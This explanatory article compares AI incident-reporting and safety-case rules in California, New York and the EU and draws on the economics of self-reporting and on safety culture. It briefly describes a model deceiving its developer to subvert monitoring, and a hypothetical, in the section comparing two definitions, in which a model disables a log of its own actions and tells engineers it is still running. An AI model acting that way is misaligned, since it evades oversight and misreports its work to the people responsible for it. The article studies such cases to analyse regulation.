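# How organisations respond to AI incident-reporting and safety-case rules

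## What AI incident-reporting and safety-case rules require

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or acted outside the limits its developer set. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both practices are older than AI. Airlines and hospitals have filed incident reports for decades, and the operator of a British offshore oil platform must write a safety case before production starts. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that require AI companies to report certain failures and explain in writing how they manage the most serious risks.

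These laws are based on the expectation that a company will find and fix more hazards if it has to report its failures and defend its judgments. Sceptics expect the company to get better at managing the rule instead. The outcome depends a good deal on how the duties are worded, because the wording determines what a company must do to comply and what it can avoid.

The company that built or supplied the system writes the incident report for a regulator, usually within days of the event. The European Commission says its own scheme is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. These purposes can conflict. A regulator needs a long and candid account of what went wrong to warn other companies, but the reporting company has reason to write a short one if it expects the account to support a fine.

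A company writes a safety case before any harm occurs, for either a regulator that can refuse permission or the executives who decide on a release. In it, the company makes a claim, such as that a model cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and argues for that claim using evidence such as test results. Unlike a file of test results, a safety case includes an argument that critics can check for a faulty step.

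### Incidents, near misses and thresholds

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A reporting threshold is the level of harm or risk above which a company must report, and each law sets its own.

These thresholds do not rest on an agreed definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run outside government, includes these "near harm" events. The EU's legal definition requires that harm has occurred, as does the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose terms many governments use. Older high-risk industries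 collect reports of near misses systematically, because near misses are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The paper found no widely adopted system for collecting such reports about AI.

### California: SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It binds "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", of which the statute recognises four kinds:

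1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

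A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

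Three of the four kinds therefore require that harm has already occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California. The statute's whistleblower chapter defines the same phrase more widely and counts weight theft that causes only property loss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two weeks before the governor signed the bill, says that the bill's author restricted some incident types to actual harm to meet opposition. The author also dropped an independent audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for the same reason.

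The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The statute does not require the developer to explain the cause or name a remedy.

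Few people will read the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The Office and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal bodies and state agencies. The public gets an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so at the end of 2026 outsiders have no official count of the critical safety incidents companies have reported.

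A second confidential channel covers models that a company uses internally, which may be much more capable than any it sells. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the Office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty covers only assessments that exist, and the developer sets out in its own published framework how often and how thoroughly to assess.

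Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for "large" developers, and it is negligible for the leading developers. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million must report but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

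### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copy California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word.

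The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by leaving its internal inquiry open. SB 53 uses only the word "discovering", which leaves more room for argument about when a worrying log entry became a discovered incident. Neither wording covers an event that the company never noticed, and companies miss many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

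Fines, which again apply only to large developers, are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the original $10 million and $30 million. Reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises cyber-incident reporting by banks and insurers. Unlike California's office, this one may write rules, including rules requiring further information after an incident. New York could therefore later require developers to report causes and remedies, which neither statute now demands.

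### The European Union: two duties, one of them in limbo

The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Both use the term "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

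This threshold is far lower than California's on the scale of harm, since one death is enough. But the harm must have happened.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit drops to 10 days for a death and to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. Neither American statute has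 anything like these last duties. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves deaths and injuries to the device regulations.

Article 73 formally applies today but has little practical effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported as in force in July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the current dates. The sections that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 73 is in another chapter, which kept its original date of 2 August 2026. The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has therefore begun before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and a regulator seems unlikely to punish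 a provider for breaching it before December 2027. The recitals of the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, attribute the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The duty for general-purpose AI, in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, has applied since August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign as a way of meeting the Act's requirements. Signatories must report within two days if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity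 breach, according to BCLP, a law firm. The longest reporting deadline is 15 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says companies must also provide updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The reports must include the chain of events, the corrective actions and an analysis of root causes.

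The Code also asks companies to collect information before anything goes wrong because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the traces of what led up to an incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of it.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (since January 2026) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Excluded, except deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk |
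| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four kinds | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (since August 2026, but high-risk rules start December 2027) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Set by each member state | Excluded |
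| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (since August 2025) | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101 as adopted in 2024) | Excluded, though the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |

### One event under two definitions

Suppose a developer in San Francisco lets its newest model maintain the company's internal software. The model switches off a log of its own actions to finish a job sooner and tells the engineers that the log is still running. An engineer notices nine days later. Nobody is hurt, and no customer has used the model.

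Nothing reportable has happened under the EU definition, because there has been no death, injury, damage to infrastructure or property, or breach of anybody's rights.

Under SB 53, the event fits most of the fourth category, since the model deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring outside any test. The final clause also requires that the manner of the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer could say it does not, because the log covered a routine job and nothing connects it to 50 deaths. A safety researcher at the same company could say it does, because the statute lists evading the developer's control as one of three routes to catastrophe, and a model that lies about its own logs has begun to do that. Both readings seem defensible. The company chooses between them in private, and if it decides the clause is not met, SB 53 does not require it to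 tell the Office of Emergency Services that it considered the question.

In other cases, the EU requires a report and California probably does not. For example, a European ambulance service might use a product built on the same model to rank emergency calls. If the product ranks one call too low and the caller dies, the provider will have at most 10 days to report the death once the EU's high-risk rules apply. In California, the developer probably would not have to report it, because a ranking error is hardly a loss of control and one death is far below the threshold of 50.

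### How close the laws come to a safety case

None of these laws requires a safety case, but they do require three other kinds of document that people sometimes describe as safety cases.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, choose mitigations, use outside assessors, protect model weights and govern internal use. The framework makes no claim about any particular model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standard for the disclosures and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that never uses outside assessors could comply by saying so.

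California requires large developers to publish a summary of the risk assessment for each new model, including the results, when they release it. New York will require the same. But a safety case is an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable, and a company can report the results of a dangerous-capability test without making that argument.

The EU's Model Report comes closest to a safety case. A signatory to the Code must submit one to the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the report as covering the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and mitigated its systemic risks. Under the Code's fourth commitment, the company must also set criteria for acceptable risk, use them to decide whether to proceed, and give its reasons in the report. The report therefore contains a claim, evidence and a justification for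 one model, which are the main ingredients of a safety case. However, no regulator has to accept the argument before the model is released, as one does for an oil platform, and the Code is voluntary. The recitals on EUR-Lex describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and a company that declines to sign can try to satisfy the Act by other means.

New York's original RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A prudent developer would have needed something like a safety case on file to show that it had complied, though the Act did not use that term. Cooley notes that the amendments removed both the prohibition and the requirement for an annual independent audit. California and Illinois have since moved towards outside audits.

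Under the American laws, both states can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The developer writes that framework and may change it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A detailed promise therefore exposes the company to a penalty that a vague one would not.

### Learning and coping

A company can respond to such rules with learning or with coping behaviour, and the two look much alike in its filings. Learning is a change in practice, traceable to a report or an analysis, that makes a failure less likely to recur. Coping behaviour reduces the company's exposure to a rule without reducing the hazard the rule targets. In the invented case above, a developer that rebuilt its logs so that no model could switch them off would have learned, whether or not it filed a report. If it had filed on day 14 and left the logs unchanged, that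 would have been coping behaviour, even though it complied with SB 53.

The best sign that a company has learned from a particular event is a dated change that its own records tie to that event, such as a new monitor, a withdrawn permission or a delayed release. Fewer repeats of the same failure are also good evidence, provided the company looks for that failure at least as hard as before. Voluntarily reporting near misses is some evidence too, especially if the company traces the causes to management decisions and not only to the model or the user.

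Coping has its own signs. Events cluster just below the reporting threshold, or are reclassified below it after lawyers review them. Reports have every required field filled in but contain nothing that would help prevent a recurrence. The company may also rewrite its framework to permit what it was already doing.

The number of reports is a poor guide to either. A company that files ten may have worse systems than a rival that files none, or it may have better monitoring or a more cautious legal department. Because the state filings are confidential, outsiders have little means of telling which. Neither definition depends on motive. An engineer who leaves a fault in place, sincerely believing that a thorough report has dealt with it, has still helped the organisation to cope.

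## The case that companies will report when hiding costs more

Economists who study law enforcement expect a company to report a failure that outsiders don't know about only if reporting costs less than hiding it. If they are right, whether a rule produces learning or coping depends mostly on the costs it attaches to reporting and hiding, and a legislature that dislikes the result should change those costs. Rational-compliance design means drafting a law on that assumption.

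The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker. His *Crime and Punishment* (1968) described an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $10 million fine imposed on one offender in ten deters about as well as a $2 million fine imposed on one in two, since the expected penalty is $1 million either way. The state has to pay inspectors to detect offences, but raising a fine costs it almost nothing, so Becker's analysis favours few inspections and large fines.

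*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends Becker's model by letting offenders report themselves. Suppose the fine for a chemical spill is $10 million and the regulator detects 30% of spills. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay $3 million. If the regulator charges companies slightly less than $3 million when they come forward, they will do so, and spilling will be hardly more attractive than before because its expected cost has barely changed. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the regulator saves the money it would have spent finding these offenders, and that the offenders pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

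The argument applies even to managers who want to be honest. They still have to justify the expense to their board and compete with rivals who may have kept quiet, and both are easier if reporting costs little. The argument also explains why one company might report a fuel leak promptly but hide a data breach, which is puzzling if reporting depends on a company's character.

### The reporting condition

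A company reports if

R < q(F + D)

Here R is the cost of reporting, which comes from the inquiry that follows, product delays, and any lawsuits or lost customers if the report gets out. q is the chance that somebody discovers an unreported event, and F is the fine for not reporting it. D is the other damage when a concealed event comes to light. D is normally larger than R because it includes both the harm the news would have done anyway and the extra harm from having hidden the event.

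In an invented example, a developer's model has deceived its engineers, and reporting this would cost the developer $20 million. The fine for not reporting is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows, and exposure would cost another $40 million. If the chance of discovery is 30%, hiding the incident has an expected cost of 0.3 × $41 million, or $12.3 million, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the developer hides it.

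The company would report if the chance of discovery rose above about 49% (20 divided by 41), or if the chance stayed at 30% and the fine reached about $26.7 million. California's maximum fine has little effect in this example, since the threshold would be 50% with no fine at all. The EU's maximum for general-purpose models, 3% of annual turnover, would be $300 million for a company with turnover of $10 billion. With the other figures unchanged, that company would report at any chance of discovery above 6%. A regulator would seldom impose the maximum for a late report, but even a tenth of it would exceed the $26.7 million needed at a 30% chance of discovery.

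A legislature can also lower the cost of reporting. If confidentiality cut that cost from $20 million to $12 million, the developer would report even if the fine and the chance of discovery stayed the same. This is the best economic argument for exempting SB 53 reports from public records law.

A hidden failure also becomes more likely to be discovered over time, as the company's engineers change jobs and fall out with their managers. If the chance of discovery were 30% each year, it would be 51% over two years, and a developer that looked two years ahead would report. Some executives don't look that far ahead, and those who expect to leave next year have less reason to. The condition treats the company as a single person with a single set of costs, which is a serious simplification when reporting harms one person and exposure harms another.

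### Why a company might prefer not to look

The argument so far assumes that the developer knows about its failure. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied companies that must pay to find out whether they have a problem. Their opening example is the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, which carried out a costly review of its own operations and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the results, and the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that the department would never have known about otherwise.

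An internal investigation produces documents and leaves employees who know what it found, so the regulator is more likely to detect anything the company doesn't repair. In one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's examples, the chance of detection is 30% for a company that has investigated and 15% for one that has not. Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm and would cost $6 million to repair. The regulator sets the fine at $33.3 million, so that a company that has investigated faces an expected fine of $10 million, equal to the harm. A company that knows about the leak will repair it. But a company that has not looked faces an expected fine of only $5 million. Finding the leak would lead it to spend $6 million on the repair instead, so it would rather not know, even if the investigation were free.

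Doubling the fine does not solve this. A company that has not investigated now expects to pay $10 million, which equals the harm, but one that has investigated expects to pay $20 million for the same leak. The company that has investigated would spend up to $20 million to prevent $10 million of harm, and companies still have a reason not to investigate, because doing so raises the fine they expect.

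In that model, only the higher chance of detection deters a company from looking for problems. AI incident rules add a second deterrent, because the duty to report begins when the company learns of the event. Suppose the earlier developer does not yet know whether its model has a problem, and an investigation costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of finding one. If the developer obeys the law and reports any problem it finds, at a cost of $20 million, the expected cost of looking is $1 million plus half of $20 million, or $11 million.

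If the developer does not look, there is a 50% chance that the problem exists and, if it does, a 30% chance that an outsider discovers it, at a cost of $40 million. The developer pays no fine, because it knew of nothing to report. Not looking therefore costs an average of 0.5 × 0.3 × $40 million, or $6 million. Looking costs $5 million more. Since the developer benefits from a repair in only half of cases, it will look only if a repair is worth more than $10 million to it.

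The duty to report discourages an honest developer from looking for problems more than it discourages an unscrupulous one. If the unscrupulous developer would hide any problem it found, at an expected cost of $12.3 million, looking costs it $7.15 million in all, and it will look as long as a repair is worth more than $2.3 million.

The table repeats the same calculation for some possible changes to the rule, keeping the cost of an investigation, the cost of reporting and the damage from exposure unchanged.

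| Rule | What the developer does with a problem it finds | Expected cost of looking | Expected cost of not looking | A repair must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m fine, 30% chance of discovery | Hides it | $7.15m | $6m | $2.3m |
| The same, but the developer always obeys the law | Reports it | $11m | $6m | $10m |
| $27m fine for hiding a known problem | Reports it | $11m | $6m | $10m |
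| $27m fine, payable even if the developer never looked | Reports it | $11m | $10.05m | $1.9m |
| $1m fine, 50% chance of discovery | Reports it | $11m | $10m | $2m |

A large fine for concealment makes a developer report the problems it knows about, but also gives it a good reason to investigate less. A higher chance that outsiders will discover a problem encourages the developer both to investigate and to report. Becker's preference for large fines over frequent inspection therefore looks doubtful when offenders can choose how much to know.

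Fining ignorance also works in the table, but the regulator has to establish that the company did not look. Pfaff and Sanchirico would ideally charge more to companies that failed to investigate, so that the expected fine equals the harm whether or not a company looked. Because a regulator can rarely observe that effort, they suggest inferring it from other evidence, such as how the violation came to light. Suppose 70% of investigating companies that get caught are caught through a revealing document, against 20% of the others. The regulator can then charge one and a third times the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it does not, so that every company's expected fine equals the harm. (The article prints "one-third", but the arithmetic works only with one and a third.) A company with an incriminating document pays less because the document is evidence that it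 investigated.

Another of their proposals, "inverse negligence", adds a penalty for any harm that the company would have repaired had it known. The extra penalty is for not knowing, whereas criminal law usually treats an offence as worse when the offender knew.

The American AI laws do this only in small ways. A developer can be fined for skipping monitoring it promised to do. New York's "reasonable belief" standard makes it harder to ignore a worrying log, but does nothing when no log was kept. California's duty to summarise internal risk assessments even favours developers that make none.

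Developers do have commercial reasons to look for problems in their models. A model that lies to its own engineers will probably lie to customers too, and fixing that could easily be worth more than $10 million. The disincentive to look matters most for problems that would mainly hurt outsiders, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, because customers are unlikely to stop paying for a coding assistant over its knowledge of virology.

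### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of an approach that tries to make discovery more likely without putting the state in charge of engineering. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result, and it called its approach "trust but verify". Ronald Reagan made the phrase famous in talks with the Soviet Union over an arms treaty that sent inspectors to each side's missile sites.

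The case for trust is that developers understand their models better than any state agency does, so Bommasani and colleagues would let policy build on developers' expertise. In return, developers would publish information about their systems to clear standards, and others would get the means to check it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers, legal "safe harbours" for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. They found, from the history of consumer products and energy, that relying on industry expertise worked better alongside independent checks on safety claims.

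Protected whistleblowers raise q, the chance of discovery in the reporting condition. Outside testers also raise it, and they may find problems that the developer never looked for. A reporting duty alone creates a fine for silence but does not change the chance of discovery.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma about evidence. Legislators who act before they have enough evidence may lock in bad rules, but waiting for it may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues argue that what companies disclose under SB 53, and what government bodies find when they check, can inform the next law. This is a reasonable defence of a modest statute, but it depends on government bodies being able to check. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues wrote that California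 still needed a stronger system for evaluating models and sufficient reporting of serious incidents to the government.

### Polluters who turned themselves in

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies something close to Kaplow and Shavell's bargain since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic self-auditing can avoid the entire "gravity" component of the fine, which reflects the violation's seriousness. Under the original terms, as Pfaff and Sanchirico describe them, the company had to disclose the violation within 10 days of discovery, correct it within 60, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate throughout. A company that met every condition except systematic auditing got a 75% reduction in that component. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm did not qualify. The EPA later extended the disclosure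 deadline to 21 days.

Many companies wanted more than the federal policy offered. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a later article by Pfaff and Sanchirico, reports that several states had already made self-audits legally privileged, so they could not be used as evidence in court, and that some proposed full immunity for companies that reported and corrected their violations. Even so, nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the federal policy between 1997 and 2003.

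Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether facilities that reported their own violations became cleaner. They matched each of 688 such facilities with others in the same narrow industry that had not disclosed violations but had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the two preceding years. The full sample was 19,986 facilities, all subject to the Clean Air Act. They followed each facility from two years before the disclosure to five years after and counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and tank ruptures.

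After disclosure, the expected number of releases fell by 20% relative to the comparison group, or about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections also fell by 17%, although the EPA had never promised to inspect these facilities less. Some officials had told the researchers that disclosure made them more suspicious, because they thought a facility with one problem probably had others.

The improvement came from facilities with clean records over the previous two years, whose releases fell by 23%. Releases fell by 7% at facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Leniency for companies that reported their own violations seems to have helped careful companies become more careful, but there is little sign that it reformed the others. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that the disclosers complied better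 with regulations, and concluded that these facilities had earned the lighter enforcement they received.

Matching cannot remove every difference between companies that report their own violations and those that do not. A new plant manager who cares about safety might both report an old violation and maintain the tanks better. The count of accidental releases also came from the facilities' own filings to the EPA, so a facility that stopped reporting some releases would look like one that had fewer. The bias could also run the other way, since a facility that starts auditing itself ought to notice more releases.

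Studies disagree on whether inspections and enforcement make companies more likely to report their own violations. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if inspectors had recently visited or the EPA had recently taken action against them. Sarah Stafford's *Should you turn yourself in?* (2007), which used data on hazardous waste, also found more disclosure among frequently inspected facilities. But Paul Stretesky's *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, which compares 551 companies that used the EPA's Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that did not, reports no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased its use.

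The disagreement may come from Stretesky's comparison group, which consisted of companies whose violations had already been discovered, many presumably by inspectors. If inspections prompt some companies to report their violations and catch others before they do, both groups will have been inspected often, and comparing them will hide the effect. The evidence that inspections encourage reporting is therefore stronger than a count of studies for and against would suggest.

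Stretesky also found that companies used the policy more often to disclose reporting violations, such as missing paperwork, than to disclose emissions or permit violations, which are more serious. This is partly because the policy excluded serious harm. But Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned that a company might also confess to small violations so that it would be inspected less and its large ones would stay hidden. Stafford's results for hazardous waste are consistent with this. Facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and the reduction was larger for those with poor records than for those with good ones. Toffel and Short found the opposite pattern for air pollution, where only the facilities with good records got fewer inspections. Hazardous waste regulators may have been more easily persuaded by disclosure.

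In the economic view's reporting condition, a higher chance of discovery and a larger fine are interchangeable, as long as the two multiplied together come to the same amount. The finding that fits this least well comes from Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which examined which facilities kept their promises to police themselves. The facilities most likely to follow through were those under heavy surveillance and those that had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review, in *Virtue or Else*, that companies in the programme had agreed to do more than the law required. An explicit threat may lead companies to treat such a commitment as a way to get through a dispute with the regulator, and to drop it once the dispute is over. Whatever the reason, surveillance and the threat of punishment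 had different effects, and a formula that multiplies the chance of discovery by the fine cannot represent that difference.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

The American studies compare companies that chose to disclose with companies that did not. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead ran an experiment, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

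Gujarat required its more polluting plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and sent the readings to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client, and this skewed the readings, a suspicious number of which fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. When researchers had independent engineers measure the same chimneys, they found that 59% did.

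The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could neither choose its auditor nor withhold the money. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures matched the engineers'.

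Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied with the pollution limits. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, even though the limits and fines had not changed. Some plants evidently found it cheaper to pollute less once the regulator was likely to receive accurate readings.

This experiment is the best evidence for the economic view, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the honest plants were just better run. It also shows that outside audits are of little use when the company controls the auditor's income. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at the same time, so a government cannot tell from it which of these changes it could safely leave out.

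### What AI rules have in common with these schemes

Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for hiding an incident but not for reporting one, so the law provides the lower penalty for honesty that Kaplow and Shavell's scheme depends on. But the difference is tiny, and it may disappear if the report reveals that the developer broke its own safety framework, which is a separate violation. The EPA designed its policy more carefully. It reduced the fine for the underlying violation only if the company corrected the problem, whereas California requires no correction.

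AI rules are weakest at uncovering problems that companies don't report. The facilities that reported their own violations to the EPA could be inspected whether or not they reported, and inspectors could reward a good record with fewer visits. California has no comparable inspection programme for frontier developers, although its 2026 proposals for outside verification would be a step towards one. For now, an employee is the most likely source of a disclosure that a company doesn't want. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which helps with events that someone inside the company has noticed and understood, but not with problems that nobody has looked for.

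If outside audits become compulsory, the experience in Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid will matter as much as the audit itself. An audit firm that a developer selects, pays and can replace the next year is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors who found 7% of plants over the limit.

The violations in the American studies were also mostly small, and the Audit Policy excluded serious harm by design. SB 53 deals almost entirely with serious harm, where lawsuits and lost customers could make R far larger than it was for a factory admitting to a missing form. However, a death or a crippled power grid is hard to hide, which makes reporting more likely. Deception inside a company is easier to conceal, and the evidence from polluters gives little idea of how often a developer would disclose it.

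In Gujarat, an engineer could also take a second reading from the same chimney, but no instrument measures "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that kept quiet about a borderline event may therefore be able to defend its silence even after the event becomes public. That possibility lowers the expected fine further, because the $1 million must also be multiplied by the chance that the developer loses the argument.

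## The case that people report when they are protected from blame

The economic account treats a company as a single person, but companies learn of many failures from employees, often the ones who made the mistake. Many people who work on safety in aviation and medicine therefore argue that protecting employees from punishment brings in more reports than threatening companies with fines.

Suppose an air traffic controller misjudges a gap and two airliners pass much closer than the rules allow. Nobody is harmed, and only the controller notices. Even a huge fine for staying silent would hardly be a threat, because the chance that anyone else will find out is close to zero, while a controller who reports the mistake could lose their licence. Fining the employer for unreported events might make things worse, because controllers know that managers who face a heavy fine have more reason to punish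 whoever caused it.

The reports lost in this way matter because most incidents do no damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A regulator can learn of a death in other ways, but it will seldom hear about a harmless slip unless a doctor or nurse reports it. The review also cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Such a survey is weaker evidence than data on how doctors actually behave, and Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous systems.

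A paper presented to ICAO (2003), the United Nations aviation agency, argued that complete reporting requires a culture free from the threat of punishment. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, had already told Moxon, a journalist writing for FlightGlobal, that prosecutions produce a "don't get caught" culture with few reports and little improvement.

### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

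The psychologist James Reason supported a "just culture", in which people can report their errors without fear but everyone understands which conduct will still be punished. He opposed a general amnesty, writing in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) that workers usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and lose respect for managers who let them carry on.

Reason illustrated the distinction with three aircraft technicians who inspect a fuselage at night and all miss the same crack. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires. The second walks underneath with a torch because it is less effort. The third does the same because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights and the aircraft is about to leave. The second and third technicians broke the same rule. Whether somebody broke a rule is a poor test of blame, because Reason blamed the second technician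 but thought the company ultimately responsible for the third.

Reason preferred a "substitution test", which came from an airline training captain. If a different person in the same job, with comparable training and experience, would probably have done the same as events unfolded, punishment only hides the fault in the system. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from a network of airlines, unions and regulators, draws the line for punishment at recklessness. A negligent person fails to see a risk they should have seen, while a reckless person sees the risk and takes it without justification. Reason wrote in the foreword that aviation organisations using such tests judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. He offered this figure as a general indication, without data.

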